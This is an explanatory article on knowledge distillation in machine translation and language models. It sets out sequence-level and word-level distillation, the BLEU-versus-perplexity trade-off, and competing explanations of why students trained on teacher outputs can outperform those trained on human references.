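# Why models trained on a teacher's outputs can outperform models trained on ground-truth labels, and what the evidence shows

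## What is compared when a student learns from a teacher instead of from human answers

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Usually, the aim is to produce a smaller model that imitates a large one but needs little enough computation to run on a phone or serve millions of users. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, credit the classical form of the method to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, who worked with classifiers. Researchers have since applied it to translation and large language models.

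A student can also learn without a teacher, from the answers that come with a dataset. These answers, usually written by people, are called the ground truth (also human targets, real targets or, in translation, references). In many experiments, though far from all, the same student scores higher on new examples after training on the teacher's answers than after training on the human ones. This is surprising because, in the simplest case, the teacher learned the task from those same human answers and makes mistakes that they don't contain, some of which end up in the student's training data.

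### The recipe and its losses

For translation, Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, set out a procedure of three steps:

1. Train a teacher on source sentences and their human translations.
2. Let the teacher translate every source sentence in the training set.
3. Train the student on the source sentences paired with the teacher's translations.

One of their example sentences is *Bis 15 Tage vor Anreise sind Zimmer-Annullationen kostenlos*, apparently from a hotel's booking terms. An English translator could correctly write "Room cancellations are free of charge up to 15 days before arrival", "Cancelling a room costs nothing until 15 days before arrival", or several other versions. The dataset holds only the one its translator happened to choose. Suppose it is the version with "Cancelling". The teacher learns from this pair and many others, some of them also about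 fees and bookings. In step 2 it translates the German sentence itself and may well produce the more conventional "Room cancellations are free of charge". The student then learns from the teacher's translation instead of the human one.

Ordinary training adjusts the student so as to raise the probability that it gives to the human answer. Write $\mathbf{s}$ for the German sentence, $\mathbf{y}$ for the human translation with its $J$ words $y_1, \dots, y_J$, and $p$ for the student's probabilities. The quantity to minimise is the negative log-likelihood:

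$$L_{\text{NLL}} = -\log p(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{s}) = -\sum_{j=1}^{J}\log p(y_j\mid\mathbf{s},\,y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})$$

Each word of the human translation adds a term to the loss that depends on the probability the student gave that word, given the words before it. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1, and 0.1 adds 2.3. If the student expects "Room" where the dataset has "Cancelling", the loss at that position is high, although "Room" would have begun an equally good translation.

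Sequence-level distillation puts the teacher's distribution over whole translations, $q(\mathbf{t}\mid\mathbf{s})$, where the single human answer stood:

$$L_{\text{SEQ-KD}} = \sum_{\mathbf{t}\in\mathcal{T}} \bigl[-\log p(\mathbf{t}\mid\mathbf{s})\bigr]\cdot q(\mathbf{t}\mid\mathbf{s})$$

The set $\mathcal{T}$ contains every possible output, and this makes the sum hopeless to compute: with a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about $10^{47}$ strings of ten words alone. Kim and Rush therefore replace the whole distribution with its mode, the single output to which the teacher gives the highest probability. Finding the exact mode is also out of reach, so they approximate it with beam search. A beam search of width five keeps the five most probable first words, extends each of them with every word in the vocabulary, keeps the five most probable two-word beginnings, and goes on like this until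 the sentences end. (With a width of one, the method is greedy decoding.) The best finished sentence is the output $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$, and the loss shrinks to

$$L_{\text{SEQ-KD}} \approx -\log p(\hat{\mathbf{y}}\mid\mathbf{s})$$

which is the ordinary loss with $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ in place of $\mathbf{y}$. The training code stays the same; only the file of target sentences changes.

Using one output to stand in for so large a distribution is a crude approximation, as Kim and Rush remark. They defend it mainly by noting that beam search already worked well in translation. They also mention random samples from the teacher as an alternative, which is more faithful in principle because the full sum is the average of $-\log p(\mathbf{t}\mid\mathbf{s})$ over such samples. Unlike the mode, samples keep the teacher's variety of wording, so the two could help a student for different reasons. By 2024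 the strongest translation recipes had moved to minimum Bayes risk decoding, which picks the candidate that agrees best with the others in a pool. *Don't Throw Away Data* (Wang, Briakou and colleagues, 2024) proposes training on several of these high-scoring candidates instead of one, to give the student some of the teacher's diversity.

Word-level distillation leaves the human sentence in place and changes what the student should predict at each position in it:

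$$L_{\text{WORD-KD}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{k} q(t_j=k\mid\mathbf{s},\,y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})\,\log p(t_j=k\mid\mathbf{s},\,y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})$$

Here $k$ runs over the vocabulary. Suppose a human answer begins "Cancelling a room costs". After "Cancelling a room", the ordinary loss counts only "costs" as the right next word. A teacher might give 0.5 to "is", 0.3 to "costs" and the remainder to other words, and the student is trained to match all of these probabilities. Kim and Rush mix this loss with the ordinary one, so the human words serve as both context and targets. In sequence-level distillation with beam search, the student's loss does not use the human words at all.

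A soft target is a full set of probabilities, like the teacher's, and a hard target is a single chosen answer. Fang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a picture labelled "cat", for which a teacher might give 0.72 to cat, 0.20 to fox, 0.06 to dog and 0.02 to rabbit. The hard label omits the information that this cat looks rather like a fox. A setting called the temperature controls how soft the target is. At a temperature of 2, cat's share falls to 0.50, at 0.5 it rises to 0.92, and as the temperature approaches zero the soft target becomes a hard one. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-Autoregressive Machine Translation* (Zhou, Gu and Neubig, 2019) describes sequence-level distillation as this zero-temperature limit, with whole sentences as the possible answers.

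The best-known explanation of distillation therefore cannot apply unchanged. Hinton's "dark knowledge" is the information in the probabilities of the answers that were not chosen. Gordon and Duh (2019), in *Explaining Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation as Data-Augmentation for Neural Machine Translation*, point out that a student trained on finished teacher translations never receives those probabilities. It gets one hard target per input, just as it would from a human translator. Much current distillation also uses finished outputs. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) traces the practice of fine-tuning language models on a teacher's written-out reasoning back to Kim and Rush.

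### What the teacher learned from

The advantage of a teacher's outputs over human answers is hardest to explain when teacher and student have the same data. Zhou and colleagues describe this as common practice for translation models that output all their words at once, where the teacher also has roughly as many parameters as the student. With language models, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*, fine-tune a teacher of 70 billion parameters and students of 1 to 8 billion on the same instructions and responses. But all of these models were already pretrained on a huge body of text, and the largest has presumably retained more of it, so its answers may draw on that knowledge even though the fine-tuning set is shared.

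In other experiments the teacher has clearly had more data than the student. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) notes that most earlier results assume a shared dataset, and its experiments instead train students on fractions of the full set. In one comparison, Liu and colleagues replace their own teacher with a model that had much broader instruction training. Researchers who fine-tune a small model on GPT-4's answers are also using a teacher with more data. A gain in these experiments may only mean that the teacher's answers contain information missing from the student's dataset, so it is weak evidence about the case where both have the same data.

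In self-distillation, the teacher is an earlier version of the student. Fang and colleagues describe the usual versions, where the target comes from an earlier stage of training or from a running average of the student's parameters. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent variant in which one model is both teacher and student. The teacher copy has the human answer in its prompt, the student copy has only the question, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each word of the human answer. Zhu, An and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning on a hard target pushes down other valid continuations that the model would have allowed. A larger teacher or extra data cannot explain a gain from self-distillation. However, some papers also use the term for a separate network with the teacher's architecture that starts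 again from random weights, so the term alone does not show which comparison a paper ran.

### BLEU, perplexity and the advantage of a common style

Translation researchers mostly score systems with BLEU, a number from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with one or more human references. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) explain the calculation in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*. BLEU takes the proportions of the system's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in a reference and calculates their geometric mean. It then applies a penalty if the output is too short.

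Suppose the reference for the hotel sentence is "Cancelling a room costs nothing until 15 days before arrival" and the system produces "Room cancellations are free of charge up to 15 days before arrival". Ignoring capitals, 5 of the output's 12 words match the reference, as do 3 of its 11 word pairs, 2 of its 10 triples and 1 of its 9 four-word sequences. The BLEU score is about 22 out of 100, even though the translation is correct. BLEU pools its counts over a whole test set, so one such sentence has little effect on the overall score.

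Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. It is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per word, so a perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among eight equally probable words. BLEU scores the model's output against the reference, while perplexity depends on the probability the model gives to the reference, so the two can disagree. A student that has learned only the teacher's most probable wordings gives very little probability to "Cancelling a room costs nothing", so its perplexity on human text is high even though its single best output may be excellent.

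Scoring with BLEU against human references does not necessarily favour the student trained on human translations. The teacher learned from many human translations, and its most probable output tends towards their most common wording, which is more likely to overlap with an unseen reference than one translator's unusual phrasing. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (Freitag, Grangier and Caswell, 2020) argues that references cluster in "translationese", a style that keeps traces of the source language such as its word order, and that overlap scores favour systems with this style over equally accurate ones without it. Part of a BLEU gain may therefore come from more conventional phrasing, which would not affect accuracy on maths problems with one numerical answer.

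### Five explanations

Losses of this kind reach their minimum when the student's distribution equals the target distribution. With unlimited capacity, unlimited data and perfect optimisation, a student trained on human answers would learn exactly how people translate, while one trained on the teacher's samples would learn only the teacher's imperfect version. Any gain from distillation must therefore come from some limit on the student or its data, from something the teacher learned elsewhere, or from a score that depends only on the student's best output. The literature offers five main explanations, and more than one may apply.

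Kim and Rush proposed the simplification explanation, which is that teacher outputs are more uniform than human answers, so a student of limited capacity can fit them better. The student can concentrate on translations around the teacher's mode instead of using parameters on every way a sentence might be translated. If this explanation is right, mixing the human answers back in should hurt a small student, because it makes the data more varied again.

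The noise explanation is that human translations contain slips and personal habits that the source sentence doesn't call for, and a teacher trained on many translators averages these out. The gain should then fade when an input has practically one right answer, whatever the student's size. Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, prove a version of the noise explanation for generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. In their setting, the student reaches the same final solution with human labels or teacher predictions, but teacher predictions make training more efficient because they remove the variance of the labels from each step. Their ideal teacher supplies the average label, which a beam-search output does not, so the theorem fits soft targets better than it fits Kim and Rush's method.

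Gordon and Duh propose the regularisation explanation, that a student with too few examples overfits by learning the peculiarities of those examples. Teacher outputs then act as extra data that pull the student towards solutions that also work on new sentences. On this view the mixing test should give the opposite result, with a student trained on human and teacher answers together doing at least as well as one trained on the teacher's answers alone.

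According to the extra-knowledge explanation, the student gains mainly because the teacher passes on some of what it learned from data the student never sees, and the form of the answers matters less. Liu and colleagues' change of teacher tests this, because a gain from extra knowledge should disappear with abundant data if the teacher learned only from the student's own dataset, and persist if the teacher had wider training.

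The familiarity explanation applies only to pretrained students. In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) hypothesise that answers written by language models are more familiar to a language model than human answers, and that it learns better from familiar answers. They measure familiarity by the model's perplexity on the answers before fine-tuning, with lower perplexity meaning more familiar. If they are right, a student should improve by training on human answers that it has first reworded itself, even when no stronger model is involved.

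## Compressing a translation model in 2016: the first result and the first explanation

Kim and Rush, then at Harvard, wanted a translation model small enough to run on a phone. The strongest systems of 2016 were far too large, so Kim and Rush trained smaller networks and tried several ways of using a large network as their teacher.

The experiments covered English to German, with 4 million sentence pairs from WMT 2014, a yearly competition for translation systems, and Thai to English, with only 90,000 pairs from a 2015 workshop on spoken-language translation. All the models were LSTMs, recurrent networks that process a sentence one word at a time. The English–German teacher had 221 million parameters, and its two students had 84 and 49 million. The Thai–English teacher had 47 million, because larger networks did worse on so little data, and its student had 8 million. Teacher and student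 learned from the same sentence pairs, so the teacher had no extra training data.

### The gain with and without beam search

The table gives each model's BLEU on the test set with greedy decoding and with a beam of five, its perplexity on the human test translations, and the average probability it assigns to its own greedy output.

| Model | Training targets | BLEU, greedy | BLEU, beam | Perplexity | Share on top output |
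|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **English–German** | | | | | |
| Teacher, 221m | human | 17.7 | 19.5 | 6.7 | 1.3% |
| Student, 84m | human | 14.7 | 17.6 | 8.2 | 0.9% |
| Student, 84m | human, plus teacher's word probabilities | 15.4 | 17.7 | 8.0 | 1.0% |
| Student, 84m | teacher outputs | 18.9 | 19.0 | 22.7 | 16.9% |
| Student, 49m | human | 14.1 | 16.9 | 10.3 | 0.6% |
| Student, 49m | human, plus teacher's word probabilities | 14.9 | 17.6 | 10.9 | 0.7% |
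| Student, 49m | teacher outputs | 18.1 | 18.1 | 64.4 | 14.8% |
| **Thai–English** | | | | | |
| Teacher, 47m | human | 14.3 | 15.7 | 22.9 | 2.3% |
| Student, 8m | human | 10.6 | 12.7 | 37.0 | 1.4% |
| Student, 8m | human, plus teacher's word probabilities | 11.8 | 13.6 | 35.3 | 1.4% |
| Student, 8m | teacher outputs | 12.8 | 13.4 | 125.4 | 6.9% |

With greedy decoding, the 84-million-parameter student scored 14.7 when trained on human translations and 18.9 when trained on the teacher's translations, higher than the teacher's 17.7. With beam search, the student trained on human translations scored 17.6, the one trained on the teacher's translations scored 19.0, and the teacher scored 19.5.

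The beam-search gain of 1.4 points is a fairer measure of whether teacher outputs make better training data than the greedy gain of 4.2, because most of the difference between the two has to do with search. Switching from greedy decoding to a beam of five adds 2.9 points for the student trained on human targets but only 0.1 for the distilled student. The distilled student's training sentences were themselves the results of a beam search, so it had learned to produce directly the kind of output that the other student needs a search to find. Being able to skip the search matters a great deal on a phone. On a graphics processor, the 84-million-parameter student with greedy decoding translated about 1,050 words a second, against about 100 for the teacher with beam search.

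Word-level distillation improved the 84-million-parameter student by only 0.7 points with greedy decoding and 0.1 with beam search. On Thai it did about as well as the sequence-level method, slightly better with beam search (13.6 against 13.4) and worse with greedy decoding (11.8 against 12.8). Using both methods together raised the beam search scores of the Thai student to 14.2 and the 49-million-parameter student to 18.8, but gave the 84-million-parameter student no further gain. Kim and Rush conclude that word-level distillation passes on local word choices, while the sequence-level method passes on whole sentences. The Thai experiment differs from the German one in language, amount of data and student size, so it cannot show which of these differences allowed word-level distillation to match the sequence-level method.

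### Parameters around the mode

Kim and Rush attribute the gain to the student's limited size. A student trained on teacher outputs doesn't have to "waste" parameters modeling the entire space of translations. As evidence, they point to the last column of the table, which shows how much probability each model gives its own top output. The figure is 0.9% for the 84-million-parameter student trained on human translations and 16.9% for the distilled student. Because the distilled student's distribution is so concentrated, its best output is also easy to find, which explains why greedy decoding works well.

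The figure is weak evidence about capacity, however. The distilled student saw only one, rather predictable, translation of each source sentence, and a network of any size would put more probability on its top output after such training. The concentration therefore shows that the student learned a narrower distribution, but not that the narrowing freed parameters for better translation. Concentration and quality also don't always rise together in these experiments. When Kim and Rush fine-tuned the distilled 84-million-parameter student with a method that reintroduces the human translations, the share on its top output fell from 16.9% to 7.6% while its beam-search score rose from 19.0 to 19.3.

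It is also safer to say that the student concentrates on the outputs of the teacher's beam search than on the teacher's mode. Kim and Rush had expected a single output to hold a large part of the teacher's probability, but they measured 1.3%. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, computed the exact mode for a Transformer, the architecture that replaced LSTMs in translation. For more than half of the sentences in an English–German test set, the mode was the empty translation. If the same holds for the 2016 teacher, a student trained on its true modes would often have learned to output nothing. Beam search gives useful targets because it misses the empty output and returns a fluent sentence of reasonable length. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) adds that, among outputs that a model gives the same probability, those from beam search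 have higher BLEU than random samples.

### Higher BLEU, worse perplexity

The same training that raised BLEU made the students much worse at predicting human text. The perplexity of the 84-million-parameter student rose from 8.2 to 22.7, which means the geometric average probability it gave each word of a human translation fell from about 12% to about 4%. The perplexity of the 49-million-parameter student rose from 10.3 to 64.4, and the variant of that student with the highest BLEU, 18.9 with beam search, had a perplexity of 97.1.

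The distilled student is better for producing one good translation, but the student trained on human targets would be better for scoring or ranking translations written by people. Researchers had often treated perplexity and BLEU as interchangeable, since models with lower perplexity generally had higher BLEU.

Lee, Tran and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison with Transformers on the same English–German data in *On the Discrepancy between Density Estimation and Sequence Generation*. They used a teacher with 60 million parameters and students with 17, 60 and 208 million, all decoded with beam search. Distillation made the human test translations less probable under every student, but it raised BLEU only for the smallest, from 24.5 to 24.9. BLEU fell from 28.2 to 27.9 for the student the same size as the teacher and from 29.4 to 28.3 for the largest. On three of the other four language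 pairs, even the smallest student's BLEU fell slightly. The drop in likelihood therefore carries over to newer models more reliably than the BLEU gain does.

They also followed the 60-million model through training. When it trained on human targets, BLEU and the likelihood of the human test translations rose together across checkpoints, with a correlation of 0.93. When it trained on teacher outputs, the correlation was −0.76, so as the student's translations improved, it tended to assign lower probability to the human ones.

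Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models*, reproduce this trade-off with data that form eight separate clusters in a plane and a student that is a single bell-shaped distribution. Trained directly on the data, the student centers on the middle of the plane, where there are almost no points, because that is the best compromise between all eight clusters. They also fit a teacher made of four bell shapes and sample almost only from the one with the largest weight. A student trained on those samples covers some of the real clusters and misses the rest. They define precision as the average log-probability that the true distribution gives to the student's samples, and recall as the average log-probability that the student gives to the true data. Training on the teacher's samples instead of the data improved precision from −20.3 to −0.7 and lowered recall from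 −2.6 to −42.5.

The effect went in the same direction with language models. A model with 1.7 billion parameters served as the true distribution, a 360-million-parameter teacher learned from its text, and a 135-million-parameter student learned from the teacher's. When the teacher's text was sampled at a temperature of 0.8, the student had a precision of −0.8, against −5.6 for a student trained directly on the large model's text, while recall fell slightly, from −4.0 to −4.3. This is the clearest support for the idea that a small model gains by giving up coverage. However, a poor model can also have high precision, since one that repeated a single very probable sentence forever would score extremely well. BLEU doesn't reward that, because a translation has to match its source.

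### Choosing the candidate closest to the human translation

The teacher's best output can be a long way from the human translation. For the hotel sentence about free cancellation, Kim and Rush plotted the teacher's candidates and found the top one far from the human version. Training on both versions would have doubled the data and given the student two often quite different answers to the same input, which they considered a problem. They proposed a compromise, sequence-level interpolation. The teacher runs a beam search of width 35, and out of the resulting list $\mathcal{T}_K$ the student learns the candidate most similar to the human translation $\mathbf{y}$:

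$$\tilde{\mathbf{y}} \approx \underset{\mathbf{t}\in\mathcal{T}_K}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathrm{sim}(\mathbf{t},\mathbf{y})$$

The similarity measure is a version of BLEU smoothed to work on single sentences. If the human wrote "Cancelling a room costs nothing", the student might see "Cancelling a room is free" instead of the teacher's top-scoring translation, "Room cancellations are free of charge". In practice they used these sentences, with a small learning rate, to fine-tune a model already trained on human translations or teacher outputs.

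To justify this, they give an early form of the noise explanation. They suppose that each source sentence has a true translation that nobody observes, and that the dataset contains a noisy copy of it. In their toy version, the noise replaces words at random. They admit this is unrealistic, but think the account is plausible if the noise also includes synonyms and reordered phrases. If the human translation is only roughly right, the true one is probably close to it, so a similar candidate to which the teacher also assigns high probability is a good guess.

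After this fine-tuning, the distilled 84-million-parameter student scored 19.3 with beam search, and its perplexity fell from 22.7 to 15.8. Fine-tuning the teacher on candidates from its own beam also raised its greedy score from 17.7 to 19.6, about what it had previously scored with beam search (19.5). Its beam-search score rose by only 0.3. The Thai teacher similarly gained 1.3 points with greedy decoding and 0.3 with beam search.

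Neither compression nor a stronger teacher can explain an improvement in a network that stays the same size. The small gain with beam search suggests that the network mostly learned to produce, without beam search, the translations it could already find with it. The human translations also helped somewhat, because candidates were selected by their BLEU score against them, which steers a model towards whatever BLEU rewards.

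Interpolation is still in everyday use. *OpusDistillery* (de Gibert, Nieminen and colleagues, 2025) describes a public toolkit built on the pipeline that trains Firefox's translation models. By default, the toolkit takes the teacher's eight best translations of each sentence and keeps the one closest to the reference. This requires a human translation of every sentence, so only the plain method can be used on text without one.

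### What two students and two datasets left open

Kim and Rush offered the capacity explanation as a hypothesis, and their experiments do not isolate capacity as the cause. If a shortage of parameters were the main cause, the smaller English–German student should have gained more from teacher outputs than the larger one. It gained slightly less, 4.0 points against 4.2 with greedy decoding and 1.2 against 1.4 with beam search. With every method combined, the smaller student gained slightly more (2.0 points against 1.6 with beam search), but these are single scores for each model, and differences of a few tenths could be chance.

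Parameter counts are also a rough guide to capacity. About 50 million of the larger student's 84 million parameters are word embeddings, which represent each vocabulary word as a list of numbers. Kim and Rush deleted 80% of the weights in their best student and, after retraining, lost only 0.2 BLEU. They didn't prune a student trained on human translations for comparison, so the result doesn't show whether such a student had too few parameters to begin with.

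*Ensemble Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) reported soon afterwards that distillation also works when the student has the same architecture and dimensions as the teacher. One of its teachers was an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several networks, so the student still had a stronger teacher to learn from. Even so, a student does not need to have fewer parameters than its teacher to gain from distillation.

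The choice of a single output per sentence had not been thoroughly tested either. In *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Galiano-Jiménez, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2025) trained students of 65 million parameters on translations from a much larger multilingual teacher, in seven language pairs that included Swahili, Igbo and Bambara. With one translation of each of 100,000 source sentences, beam search generally produced better students than random sampling, but with ten translations of each, sampling did better. To check whether the gain came from a single good translation among the ten, they trained on only the best of each ten, chosen by an automatic quality measure, and the advantage disappeared.

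This doesn't fit the simplification explanation well, since ten different wordings are harder to fit than one. With a million source sentences, however, sampling no longer consistently beat beam search, although ten translations still beat one. Variety may have helped mainly because 100,000 source sentences are few, which fits the regularisation explanation better. None of these experiments included a student trained on human translations, so they compare ways of using a teacher but don't show whether using one is better than training on human translations.

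Wang and colleagues included human translations as training targets for 30,000 English–German sentences, and scored the students with BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality. Their smallest student scored nearly the same when trained on human translations (0.651) as on the smallest teacher's beam-search outputs (0.654). A larger student scored 0.763 with human translations and 0.752 with teacher outputs. Training on beam-search outputs evidently does not guarantee a gain, even for a small student. Both students clearly gained over human translations when minimum Bayes risk decoding chose the teacher's translation, and the smallest student's score rose further, to 0.702, with forty such translations per sentence.

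In 2016 nobody had yet trained a student on the human and teacher translations together to see whether the extra variety hurt it, as Gordon and Duh did three years later. Kim and Rush also had no measure of how much simpler the teacher's translations were. Zhang, Crego and Senellart (2018), in *Analyzing Knowledge Distillation in Neural Machine Translation*, found that distillation reduces the complexity of English–German translation. Researchers later measured that complexity with conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about a translation once the source is known.

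## Translation models that emit all words at once: simpler data for weaker students

That entropy measure comes from Zhou and colleagues, who studied students with an unusually severe limit. A standard translation model is autoregressive, which means that it produces one word at a time and takes its own earlier words into account. A non-autoregressive model produces all the words in parallel. This makes it up to about fifteen times faster, but each word can then depend only on the source sentence:

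$$p(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{s}) = \prod_{j=1}^{J} p(y_j\mid\mathbf{s})$$

Unlike an ordinary model, the student does not condition each word $y_j$ on the earlier words $y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}$, so it cannot make one word agree with another, even if it has as many parameters as its teacher.

### Two good translations and a bad mixture

*Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2017) compares such a model to a panel of translators who each supply one word without knowing what the others will write. Suppose half of the training data translates "Thank you" into German as "Danke schön" and the other half as "Vielen Dank". The best the model can do is give "Danke" and "Vielen" a probability of 0.5 each in the first position, and "schön" and "Dank" 0.5 each in the second. All four combinations have a probability of 0.25, so half of the model's outputs would be "Danke Dank" or "Vielen schön", which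 are not German phrases. An autoregressive model avoids this because once it has written "Danke", it gives "schön" a probability of 1.

Taking the most probable word in each position can produce a translation that never occurs in the data. If the data contain "Vielen Dank" 40% of the time and "Danke schön" and "Danke sehr" 30% each, the most probable first word is "Danke" (60%) and the most probable second word is "Dank" (40%), so the model outputs "Danke Dank".

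Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Learning of Non-Autoregressive Transformers* that no amount of training removes this error. The distance between the model's distribution and that of the data can't fall below a quantity called the conditional total correlation:

$$\mathrm{TC} = \sum_{j} H(y_j\mid\mathbf{s}) - H(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{s})$$

Here $H$ is entropy, or uncertainty, in bits. In the example with two equally common translations, each word has one bit of uncertainty, as does the whole phrase, so the total correlation is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If a teacher always outputs "Danke schön", all three terms are zero and the student can learn the data perfectly.

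They estimated the total correlation of English–German data at 2.50 bits, and a non-autoregressive model trained on the human translations scored 15.3 BLEU below an autoregressive one. On English–Romanian data, the estimate was 2.20 bits and the gap was 10.0 points. On an artificial dataset, the estimate was only 0.92 bits and the gap was 0.4 points. BLEU gaps on different datasets are not strictly comparable, but the gap shrinks as total correlation falls, as the theorem suggests it should. The simplification explanation assumes that the student is limited, and for these students the limit comes from the architecture, so adding parameters won't remove it.

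### One English sentence, three languages

Zhou and colleagues made the alternative translations visible by pairing each English sentence from the proceedings of the European Parliament with its German, Spanish and French translations, without indicating which language the model should produce. They trained an autoregressive and a non-autoregressive Transformer on the combined data and estimated the language of each output from word frequencies. The autoregressive model mostly kept to one language within a sentence, while the non-autoregressive model mixed them.

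They then made two datasets with only one target per English sentence. In one, they chose the target's language at random. In the other, they used the output of the autoregressive model trained on all three languages. Non-autoregressive students mixed languages less after training on either dataset than on the full one, and least after training on the autoregressive model's outputs. On Zhou and colleagues' measure of complexity, the full dataset scored 3.67, the randomly chosen targets 3.30 and the autoregressive model's outputs 2.64.

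Both reduced datasets have one target per sentence, so the number of targets can't explain the difference between them. When the language is chosen at random, the choice doesn't depend on the English sentence, so a student translating "house" still cannot predict whether the target is "Haus", "casa" or "maison". The teacher's choice does depend on the sentence, so a student can learn to predict it. The distilled data were also simpler than the human data in any single language (3.12 for German, 2.89 for French and 2.81 for Spanish), which suggests that the teacher narrowed the wording as well as the choice of language.

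### Complexity and faithfulness

The true complexity of a dataset would be the conditional entropy of whole translations, which nobody can compute for the same reason that nobody can sum over all possible outputs. Zhou and colleagues make two assumptions to get a usable figure. They treat the words of a translation as independent given the source, and they let each target word depend only on the source word to which an automatic alignment tool links it. The complexity of a dataset $d$ is then the average uncertainty about how to translate a word, over the source vocabulary $\mathcal{V}_x$:

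$$C(d) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{V}_x|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{V}_x} H(y\mid x)$$

A source word with one fixed translation adds nothing to the sum, and one with many equally common translations adds a lot. Averaging over the vocabulary keeps frequent words from dominating.

A dataset could be perfectly simple and useless, for example if every translation were the same sentence. The second measure, faithfulness, therefore compares the word translations in the altered data, $p_d$, with those in the real data, $p_r$, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For a single source word $x$ the divergence is

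$$D_x = \sum_{y} p_r(y\mid x)\,\bigl[\log p_r(y\mid x) - \log p_d(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

and the faithfulness $F(d)$ is the average of $D_x$ over the source vocabulary. Lower values mean more faithful data, and the human translations score 0 by definition.

Both measures have gaps. The complexity measure assumes that target words are independent, but the student struggles because they depend on each other. Huang, Tao and colleagues give the counterexample of data in which each word is drawn independently from a wide range of options. The complexity would be high, yet a non-autoregressive model could learn the data exactly.

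The faithfulness measure takes the dataset's translations as the standard, but these are only one sample of what translators might write. For English–German sentences with ten additional human translations, Huang, Tao and colleagues found that the teacher's output resembled those translations more closely, on average, than the dataset's translation did. Their figures work out to a sentence-level BLEU of about 35 for the teacher's output and 32 for the dataset's translation. This is evidence for the noise explanation, since the teacher's output appears to be closer to what people typically write than one person's translation is.

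Neither measure accounts for word order, which distillation also simplifies. One English sentence in the training data begins "For more than 30 years, Josef Winkler has been writing from the heart". The teacher's German translation keeps this order, while the human translator starts with Winkler's name and uses a different idiom.

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the effects of word order and word choice in *How Does Distilled Data Complexity Impact the Quality and Confidence*. Their student was the Levenshtein Transformer, which builds a translation through rounds of inserting and deleting words. On ordinary English–German data, teacher outputs raised its BLEU from 24.2 to 26.6. When they rearranged the words of every source sentence to match the order of the target, the student scored 30.0 with human translations and 29.4 with teacher outputs. This suggests that the original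 gain came from word order, though perhaps not entirely, because the rearranged source also reveals which of several possible sentence structures the translator used.

Their other experiment suggests that the benefit comes from simpler word choice. In the German–English direction, they picked different candidates from the teacher's beam, keeping faithfulness about equal. Candidates that followed the source order more closely but had slightly more varied wording produced worse students (the Levenshtein Transformer scored 29.6 BLEU, against 30.6 with the other candidates). The differences in variety were small, though, and simpler word order and simpler word choice probably both help.

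### Beam search against sampling

If a student gained only because its targets came from a teacher, the way the teacher produced them shouldn't matter much. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a 65-million-parameter autoregressive teacher and the simplest non-autoregressive student, the "vanilla" model, which produces its output in a single pass. Trained on human English–German translations, the student scored 11.4 BLEU. The table shows its scores when trained on four kinds of teacher output.

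| How the teacher produced the targets | Complexity | Faithfulness (lower is closer) | Student's BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 3.623 | 3.354 | 6.6 |
| Sampling from the ten most probable words | 2.411 | 2.932 | 14.6 |
| Greedy decoding | 1.960 | 2.959 | 18.9 |
| Beam search | 1.902 | 2.948 | 19.5 |

Random samples from the teacher made a much worse training set than the human translations, while beam-search outputs from the same teacher raised the score by 8.1 points, so the gain depends on how the teacher's outputs are selected. Unrestricted sampling also produced the least faithful translations of the four selection methods, so its low score can't be attributed to variety alone. Top-ten sampling and greedy decoding make a better comparison because their outputs are almost equally faithful. The top-ten samples are more complex, and the student trained on them scores 4.3 points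 lower.

This differs from the result of Galiano-Jiménez and colleagues, whose students did better with ten sampled translations per sentence than with ten from beam search. Those students were autoregressive and could avoid mixing the different translations together.

Zhou and colleagues also ran a small experiment with a "teacher" that makes no errors. They generated sequences from hidden Markov models, random processes simple enough to compute the exact probability of every answer, and trained small networks that label each position independently. Some networks trained on labels generated by the process, the counterpart of human data, others on the most probable sequence of labels, and others on the most probable label for each position separately. Training on the most probable sequence gave the highest number of fully correct sequences in more than 98% of runs, while training on the most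 probable label for each position gave the highest accuracy per label in more than 97%. The best simplification therefore depends on the score. The experiment doesn't separate the simplification explanation from the noise explanation, because the most probable labels are both easier to fit and free of randomness.

### Matching the teacher to the student

The main experiment paired autoregressive teachers of four sizes with students of six types, on 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs. The teachers had 16, 37, 65 and 218 million parameters and scored from 23.3 to 28.2 BLEU. The students had 66 to 73 million parameters, except for an enlarged Levenshtein Transformer with 220 million. Zhou and colleagues measured a student's capacity by its BLEU score when trained on human translations. Among the students of similar size, these scores ranged from 11.4 for the vanilla model to 25.2 for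 the standard Levenshtein Transformer, and the enlarged one scored 26.5. Most of the stronger students revise their output over several passes, which lets a word depend on the words from the previous pass.

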